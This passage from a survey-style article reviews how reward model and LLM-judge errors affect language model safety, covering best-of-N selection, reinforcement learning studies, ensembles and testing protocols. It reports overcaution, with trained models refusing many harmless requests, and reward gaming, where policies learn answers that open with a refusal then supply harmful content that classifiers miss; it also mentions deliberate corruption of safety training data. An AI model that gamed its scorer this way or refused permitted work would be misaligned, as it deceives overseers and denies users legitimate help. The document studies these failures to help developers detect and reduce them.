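where β controls how strongly scores affect the choice and λ makes the weights average 1. Suppose 99 safe answers score 2, one unsafe answer scores 3, and β = 1. Best-of-N always returns the unsafe answer. Under the new method, λ is 1.01 and the unsafe answer has a weight of 1.99 out of a total of 100, so it is returned only about 2% of the time.

The method gives up some of the benefit of a good reward model. With Skywork at N = 256, its output was unsafe 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. The method limits how much the ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes but cannot detect them. Wachi and colleagues note that their analysis covers only independently sampled answers. Systems that repeatedly revise an answer to raise its score could exploit the same errors more strongly.

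### Rare errors in reinforcement learning

Best-of-N does not change the policy model's weights, but reinforcement learning does, so one scoring error can affect many later answers. But an error on an answer the model rarely gives does less damage at first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy model and shows that how much an answer affects training depends on how likely the model already is to give it.

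Take a policy model with two possible answers, a harmful one scored 1 and a safe one scored 0. In the simplest version of their model, the probability p of the harmful answer grows at the rate

2p²(1 - p)²

The harmful answer spreads slowly while it is rare and much faster once it is common. Its probability p grows at a rate of about 0.0002 when p = 0.01 and about 0.016, or 83 times as fast, when p = 0.1. Shang and colleagues prove that scoring errors on sufficiently unlikely answers have a negligible effect over a given length of training. The longer training lasts, the rarer those answers must be for this to hold.

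*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) measured what happens to the harm that a scorer misses. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, not a reward model trained on preferences. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. On other prompts, the reward was higher when the policy model did not refuse.

On a set of human-labelled answers, Jev rated 30 of the 267 harmful answers safe with at least 93% confidence, and it never rated a harmless answer harmful with that much confidence. Lee and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps to see whether their harmful answers would shift toward the kind that Jev confidently rates safe. A separate open classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled these models' answers.

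Harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became less common during training with Jev as the reward. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts. The rate fell in all 11 runs with this reward, though only seven of the falls were statistically significant. In most runs, however, these answers made up a growing share of the remaining harmful answers, because training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed.

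Changing the form of the reward reversed the result. Lee and colleagues gave Llama a reward of 1 for any answer that Jev rated more likely safe than harmful and 0 for the rest, so an answer rated 45% likely to be harmful got the same reward as a plain refusal. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only HarmBench would have seen an improvement.

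Another pair of runs used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, in place of Jev. Missed harm rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, according to a language model used as a second judge. Most of the answers that caused the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so using it alone would not have revealed the problem.

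The levels of missed harm are uncertain. Two people checked answers from two of the Jev runs. Of the answers that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they judged only 13.3% harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. They did not check any of the runs in which missed harm rose.

Training also made some models too cautious. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, Qwen2.5 refused 17.9% before training with Jev's probabilities, 47.8% after one training run, and 76.9% after another. Llama's refusals fell slightly in one run and by almost half in the other. Jev had made no confident false alarms in the earlier check, so a scorer's error rate on fixed answers did not predict this overcaution either.

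### Benchmark scores and training results

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark scores, so it matters whether those scores predict results in use. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2, first with best-of-N. They used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the answers they selected.

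The seven tests cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, following instructions and general chat, but not safety. So the result supports using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-N in general, but not using its Safety score to do so.

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version that its developers trained with DPO scored 60.3. The table shows six of the reward models. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the training stage before preference data is used.

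| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

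Very poor reward models gave poor results, but beyond a certain level, accuracy stopped mattering. Nine reward models from the Tulu family, trained on Tulu's preference data, scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, and the policy models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling but was almost useless for PPO. It was trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy model belonged to the Tulu family. Both families come from the same base model, so the mismatch arose in later training. Two other reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did almost as badly, and changing the penalty for the policy drifting from its starting point didn't close the gap. Reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data also did worse, probably because the prompts in that data differed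 from those used in PPO.

The cause of the family effect is unclear. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers written by the language model they were built from, which could shift a policy model from another family towards an unfamiliar style. They recommend using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to train a new reward model from one's own policy model, rather than using the finished one. This gives some support to Li and colleagues' idea that each policy model has a reward model that suits it best, but the evidence concerns general ability.

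A serious loss of safety could be hard to see in these averages. If one of the nine tasks measured safety, a ten-point drop on it would lower the average by only 1.1 points, about the same as the whole spread among the nine good reward models.

### Ranking errors that do little harm

Shang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the weak link between accuracy and PPO results. Ranking accuracy counts all ranking errors as equally bad, but they do not all affect reinforcement learning in the same way. Shang and colleagues divide these errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones.

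Giving a bad answer the highest score is harmful. Giving it a middling score can also be harmful, because a policy model that often writes such answers may keep writing them instead of learning better ones. Errors on answers the policy model is very unlikely to write are mostly harmless. Errors on answers that score below the policy model's average are also mostly harmless, because training makes those answers less likely. The exception is a low score for the best available answer, which training should make more likely.

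A scoring error can even help training when it lowers the score of a mediocre answer that the policy model gives often. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy model choosing among one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8 and several bad ones worth -1. With correct scores, the policy model first settled on the mediocre answer and took a long time to leave it. When they wrongly scored the mediocre answer -1, the policy model moved straight to the excellent one.

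The same could be true of refusals. Suppose someone who feels suicidal asks about dangerous doses of a medicine, and the policy model usually gives a one-line refusal. A low score for that refusal could help training if the model sometimes writes a kind answer that withholds the doses and says where to get help, but if all its other answers include the doses, the low score trains it to give them.

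Shang and colleagues turned these ideas into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Let V be the average score that the reward model gives to the policy model's own answers to the prompt. A ranking counts as acceptable if

highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the chosen answer, V)

If the chosen answer scores 0.5 and the rejected one scores 1, ordinary ranking accuracy counts an error. If V is 2, harm-aware accuracy does not, because both scores are below V and training discourages both answers. If the rejected answer scored 3, both measures would count an error.

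This leniency is risky for safety. If the chosen answer in the first case is a proper refusal, training discourages it, and harm-aware accuracy does not count this as an error. The measure also doesn't show whether another answer scoring above V is safe. A developer using this measure to choose a reward model for safety would still need to check the scores of refusals separately.

The harm-aware measure predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but not well. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, then compared each reward model's accuracy with how much the language models improved. The rank correlation was usually higher for the harm-aware measure, but it stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement worse than accuracy on the training prompts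 did.

These tests used scores from a reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" quality, so any error in ArmoRM's scores would count as correct. Shang and colleagues do report similar trends with another reward model and with a GPT model as the judge. The prompts were general, so the experiment doesn't show which ranking errors make a policy model unsafe.

### Open training pipelines

Few open training reports give enough detail to connect a public reward model to the safety of the finished language model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one of the most complete, describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. The last stage was reinforcement learning with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the newer Skywork models.

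Chang and colleagues put this stage last to limit how long training was exposed to a preference-based reward, which they considered the easiest kind to exploit. The stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of chat quality, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The reward model and the policy model came from different families, so such a mismatch does not always prevent gains in chat quality.

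The main comparison has 20 rows of results, covering instructions, reasoning, coding, search and tool use, and none measures safety. The reward model did well on RewardBench 2's Safety domain, but the comparison doesn't show whether the final stage made the language model safer, less safe or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Other open pipelines use preference labels from a general language model instead of reward model scores. The Tulu 3 preference data contains about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The Zephyr chat models also learned from such labels, in the UltraFeedback dataset. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the later Zephyr version is less cautious because its developers filtered out refusals. If so, the cause is the choice of training examples, not a reward model's error.

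A public reward model can also distort the safety evaluation. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) uses an OpenAssistant reward model to score the harmlessness and helpfulness of four versions of OPT-350M, a small open language model. It calls this reward model reliable partly because its training data included HH-RLHF. But the OpenAssistant model that Revel and colleagues tested often disagreed with that dataset's human labels even after training on them. If the reward model overrates some kind of harmful answer, a policy model that gives more answers of that kind will look safer than it is.

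### Failures traced to a reward model

The strongest evidence that a reward model caused unsafe output comes from swapping Beaver for Skywork in best-of-256, because nothing else changed. However, the swap affected only the choice between answers, not the policy model, and a classifier judged which answers were unsafe.

The closest evidence on training is a case study in *CleanRM* (2026), which proposes a way to correct noisy preference labels with a few clean ones. Policy models trained with an ordinary reward model, or with four other correction methods, complied with harmful requests written to get past refusals, such as a request for a message persuading a teenager to try drugs. The policy model trained with *CleanRM*'s reward model refused. The paper's explanation is that noisy labels led the other reward models to score harmful answers too highly, and training then reinforced those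 answers. This is plausible, but a few sample answers don't show how often each model complied.

Better reward models do not always produce visibly safer policy models. In *HAF-RM* (2024), GPT-4 compared a policy model trained with an improved reward model to one trained with a standard reward model. On general chat, the first model's lead grew throughout training. On safety, it had a clear lead mainly in the middle of training, probably because both models later became largely harmless on the test questions. Harder questions might have revealed a lasting difference.

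Errors can also enter through a small part of the preference data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) identified safety-related features inside a reward model and used them to choose which training pairs to corrupt or clean. Small changes to the data weakened or strengthened safety alignment without hurting general chat performance. A developer who monitors only chat quality could therefore miss a drop in safety.

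No one appears to have published evidence tracing a released language model's unsafe behaviour to a particular open-source reward model, so the link remains an inference. Li and colleagues did not show it either, because they did not train a policy model on the reward models' choices between the original and rewritten answers. To establish the link, researchers would need to train the same policy model several times with two reward models that differ only in a known safety error, then have people check the resulting models' answers to both harmful and harmless requests.

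## Ways to check a reward model and limit its errors

The simplest safeguard against one reward model's errors is to use several. Suppose three reward models each rank 80% of pairs correctly and make their errors independently. A majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are right, which has a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or 89.6%. If all three make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time and the extra models add nothing. Some patterns of error even make voting worse. Three models that each get 20 of 100 pairs wrong make 60 errors between them. If those errors fall two at a time on 30 pairs, the vote is wrong on all 30 and its accuracy drops to 70%.

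A developer therefore needs reward models with different faults. These are hard to find because so many models are derived from the same earlier model, including four of the five in the medical filtering experiment. The developer can use a labelled test set to measure how much the models' errors overlap. If two models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4% of pairs. If both are wrong on 15%, a majority vote with a third model will correct very little.

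### A penalty for uncertain scores

A vote ignores how far apart the scores are. Banerjee and colleagues use that information during reinforcement learning. For each answer, they multiply PPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model by σ², the variance of the scores that several reward models give the answer, so training maximises the average of

R - σ² log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where R is the mean score. Making an answer more likely now costs more when the reward models disagree about it.

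For example, a policy model might give two answers equally often, the first with a mean score of 3 and a variance of 1, and the second with a mean of 4 and a variance of 4. Training with the ordinary penalty (σ² replaced by 1) would raise the second answer's probability to 73%, while training with the variance penalty would lower it to 33%. The paper also gives a formula for the final policy that divides each score by its variance. Adding the same constant to every score changes the policy this formula gives but not the optimal policy under the objective above, so the objective is safer to use.

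Banerjee and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with the variance penalty, using the ten reward models whose variance they had measured. They used FsfairX as a proxy for true quality. By that measure, 29% of the models trained with ordinary PPO ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance penalty. The penalty left average quality practically unchanged.

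The researchers ran six more tests in which larger language models scored the answers of Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the risk fell each time, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The scoring model gave a range for a text's aesthetic value. The researchers drew the reward at random from that range and treated its midpoint as the true value, so the errors averaged out to zero by design.

Reward models' errors on safety may not average out. If all ten models overrate harmful answers that open with an apology, their scores will agree, so the variance will be low and the penalty will have little effect. FsfairX is a doubtful standard for safety, since it scored slightly below chance on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Wherever the variance is above 1, the new penalty is stronger than the ordinary one, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall. Running ordinary PPO at several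 penalty strengths would show how much of it does.

### Avoiding answers that some people strongly dislike

Disagreement can also guide best-of-N, with no retraining. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, replace the average rating of each candidate answer with a value that gives low ratings extra weight. For n ratings R_1 to R_n, the value is

V = -(1/β) log [(1/n) Σ exp(-β R_i)]

where a larger β makes the rule more cautious. If three people rate an answer 8, 8 and 3, its average is 6.33 but its value at β = 1 is only 4.09. An answer that all three rate 5 has a value of 5, so the rule picks it. The version that did best with human raters, DARC-ε, adds a second step. It keeps the answers whose value is close to the highest and returns the one with the least disagreement.

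In a human evaluation on MT-Bench, a test of general chat, the average rating rose from 7.56 with ordinary best-of-N to 8.08 with DARC-ε. For the worst tenth of prompts, the average rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The rating rose from 7.62 to 8.34 on the prompts where people disagreed most, but by about 0.13 on the 20% of prompts with the least disagreement. Zou and colleagues describe a protocol in which one group of people supplies the ratings used to choose answers and another group evaluates the choices, so a developer who has only reward model scores, not human ratings, may gain less.

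For that situation, they reword each answer several times, score every version with a reward model and use the spread of the scores to estimate human disagreement. The spread and the actual disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.65, or 0.41 after accounting for the average score and the answer's length. Of the 100 prompts the method ranked as most disputed, 64 were also among the 100 that people disputed most, compared with 20 expected by chance. The method is accurate enough for deciding which prompts people should review first, but it doesn't expose a reward model's bias towards something that every version keeps, such as an apology.

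DARC can also combine several reward models. It puts their scores for each prompt on a common scale and again gives the lower ones extra weight. With three reward models, DARC-ε's choice beat that of ordinary best-of-N on 296 of 500 prompts and lost on 36. However, the same three models judged which choice was better, so the result mainly confirms that the rule works as designed.

None of these tests measured safety. Caution about low ratings could also make a chatbot refuse too much. Suppose the answer rated 8, 8 and 3 gives harmless advice about a medicine, and the answer everybody rates 5 is a refusal. DARC would return the refusal. A developer should therefore test the method on harmless questions that sound alarming before using it for safety.

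### Weighting separate safety rules

When a single score covers several kinds of harm, a developer cannot see which of them lowered it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, train a reward model that scores each answer on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding discrimination, and then combines the ten scores. (They are a different team from the one that wrote *Picky LLMs*.) Their method, ENCORE, sets the weight of each rule by its entropy, a measure of how evenly its ratings are spread:

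H = -Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers that receive each possible rating. Rule k then gets the weight

w_k = exp(-H_k/τ) / Σ exp(-H_j/τ)

with τ = 2 by default. Suppose one rule gives 90% of answers the same rating and the other 10% a second rating, while another spreads its ratings evenly over ten values. Their entropies are 0.33 and 2.30. If these were the only two rules, they would get weights of 73% and 27%.

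The method relies on a pattern that Xiaomin Li and colleagues found when they had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate both answers in about 70,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with the human preferences, with a correlation of -0.84 on HH-RLHF and -0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers also offer a proof that ordinary training would give high-entropy rules almost no weight. But the proof assumes that these rules do not rate correct answers above incorrect ones, which is the link it is meant to explain.

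ENCORE scored 88.5% on RewardBench's Safety section, which was not used to set its weights, compared with 85.5% when all ten rules had equal weight. The difference is about 22 of 740 items, 17 of them from Do-Not-Answer. Training began from a Skywork reward model, and Skywork's early training data overlapped with RewardBench, which may have raised both scores slightly. The overlap affects the comparison between weightings less, because both versions used the same trained network.

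A rule with low entropy can still be wrong. For example, a rule that gave nearly every answer full marks but failed any answer naming a drug would have low entropy and a large weight, and it would penalise ordinary medical advice. The weights are also the same for every prompt, so privacy counts equally in a question about someone's address and in one about explosives.

### Reward models that take a safety policy

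Even well-chosen weights build one idea of safety into a reward model. CSRM, a reward model by Jiang and colleagues, instead takes a written policy as input. To teach it to follow the policy, they took real conversations from the safety datasets BeaverTails and WildGuardMix and changed only the rules. If a safe answer breaks a newly added rule, its correct label changes to unsafe. They also paired stricter and looser versions of the same rule to teach the model how serious a violation is. In a manual check of 100 pairs, 85% were in the intended order.

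They then tested CSRM on two benchmarks not used in its training. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are unsafe with the share of unsafe answers that the model flags. On CoSApien, with 200 prompts, CSRM scored 0.946 and the best alternative scored 0.869. On DynaBench, with 543 items, CSRM scored 0.758, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was trained from, scored 0.734 when given only the policy in its prompt. A gap that small could be chance, so the extra training may bring little benefit on some policies.

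The model responds much more to an explicit permission than to the removal of a rule. Under the full policy, it flagged 84.3% of BeaverTails answers that broke a single rule. Deleting that rule lowered the rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with an explicit permission lowered the rate by 70.8 points. A novelist's writing assistant would therefore need a policy that expressly allows violent scenes, because leaving violence out of the policy would change little.

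Jiang and colleagues also used CSRM to train a Mistral model for five settings, including film production and language learning. With reinforcement learning, CSRM gave the best combined score for safety and helpfulness in all five. On average, the model trained with CSRM scored lower on safety than the one trained with the prompted Llama model as the reward (0.81 against 0.90), but higher on helpfulness (4.8 against 3.6). The combined score multiplies the two, so a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss of safety. A developer who puts safety first might prefer the prompted Llama model. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether a policy model could learn to satisfy the wording of a rule while still doing harm.

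### Language models as judges

Many developers skip reward models and prompt a general language model to judge which answer is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 such judges, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, on 2,303 pairs of answers that trained annotators had labelled. The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, and on fewer than 60% of the pairs about self-harm.

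They then paired each answer with a copy that differed only by an apology added at the start. Since both versions were equally harmful or harmless, the judge should have called a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer, and the apology shifted preferences by up to 98%. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology.

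Apologies have a much smaller effect when the two answers come from different models and differ in other ways. Adding apologies to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the win rate by up to 29 points, so a developer should run each comparison in both orders. Repeating each comparison also helps, because GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its decisions between identical runs.

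Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried combining judges into juries. One jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and the larger Llama 3, chosen partly because the last two had opposite biases about the order of answers. It was less affected by irrelevant wording than the other juries were, though apologies and answer order still affected it. It agreed with people 70% of the time, no more often than its best member. Individually, the three judges agreed with people 62%, 70% and 71% of the time, so a majority vote should have reached about 75% if their errors were independent. This estimate is rough because judges could also call a tie, but it suggests that they shared many of their errors.

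These judges are old, and newer ones may be less swayed by apologies. Still, evidence from 2026 gives little reason to trust a judge without checking it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' labels with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance when the attack method, the model under attack or the kind of request changed. It also reports that many attacks appear more successful than they are because judges mislabel the answers. This is a reason for caution about the unsafe-response rates under attack in *Picky LLMs*, which depend on a judge model's labels.

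Xiaomin Li and colleagues tested both judges and reward models on RewardBench's Safety section, a comparison neither of the two studies above makes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Scorer | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 39.0 | 89.6 | 95.6 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 as judge | 69.1 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 81.6 |
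| Llama-3.1-70B as judge | 50.7 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 73.0 |
| Ordinary reward model, started from Skywork | 80.8 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 98.1 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The reward models have higher averages because they are better at recognising refusals, which are the right answer in about two-thirds of the items. The judges are far better on the harmless questions, where ENCORE wrongly ranks the refusal first for 69 of 250 and GPT-4o for only about 11. If both halves of XSTest counted equally, GPT-4o would score 92.6% and ENCORE 85.3%.

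Newer judges also seem weaker than reward models at recognising refusals, based on the RewardBench 2 results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Judges and reward models apparently tend to err in opposite directions, so pairing one of each should catch more errors than pairing two reward models related to Skywork. A developer could accept the ranking when the two agree and send the rest to people, although none of these studies tested this.

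### Testing on one's own data

In *Picky LLMs*, Li and colleagues recommend using the reward model from the policy model's original training. This is often impossible because many developers don't release theirs. It could also backfire, because the policy model has already learned to write answers that this reward model scores highly, including any that it overrates. A different reward model might be more likely to give those answers lower scores. The original reward model is a reasonable candidate, but it needs the same testing as any other.

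The test should use prompts from the intended product and answers from the language model that the developer plans to train. For each prompt, several people should say which of two answers is safer according to the product's written policy, without knowing where either answer came from. Their errors matter. If the labels are wrong 10% of the time, a reward model that is really right on 90% of pairs will appear to be right on

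0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82%. Taking the majority of three labellers who are each right 90% of the time, and who err independently, cuts the label errors to under 3%.

The number of pairs depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an accuracy p and a margin of error m at 95% confidence, it is

n = 1.96² × p(1 - p) / m²

With p = 0.8 and m = 0.05, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.16 / 0.0025 = 245.9, which rounds up to 246 pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin would be nearly 8 points, and a margin of 2.5 points would require 984 pairs. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs about the same prompt are not, so ten of them give less information than ten pairs about different prompts.

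A test should give separate results for requests that the model should refuse and harmless requests that it should answer, with 246 pairs of each. To compare two reward models, a developer should run both on the same pairs and count those where only one is right. If the first model alone is right on 20 pairs and the second alone on 10, the first looks better, but two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

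Next, the developer should make copies of the pairs with typos, paraphrases and any layout common in the product, changing both answers in the same way. People should check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. The developer should record how many pairs the reward model now ranks in the opposite order, as well as the change in accuracy. The developer should also borrow the apology test from the work on judges, which adds "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that" to the start of a harmful answer. If this raises the answer's score above that of a real refusal, the reward model is responding to the phrase and not to what follows.

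Ranking tests don't show how training on the selected answers affects the policy model, so the last step is a small training run. For filtering, developers can fine-tune one copy of the policy model on the highest-scoring examples and another on a random selection of the same size. Each run needs repeating with different random seeds. For reinforcement learning, they can compare the policy model before and after a short run.

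The trained models should then answer plain harmful questions, harmful questions with attacks added, and harmless questions that sound alarming. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 15% requires about 700 questions per model. A language model can label that many answers, but people should check a random sample from every model, including answers it labeled safe. In longer reinforcement learning runs, the policy model's answers keep changing, so the developer should draw new pairs of answers from later versions and have people label those too.
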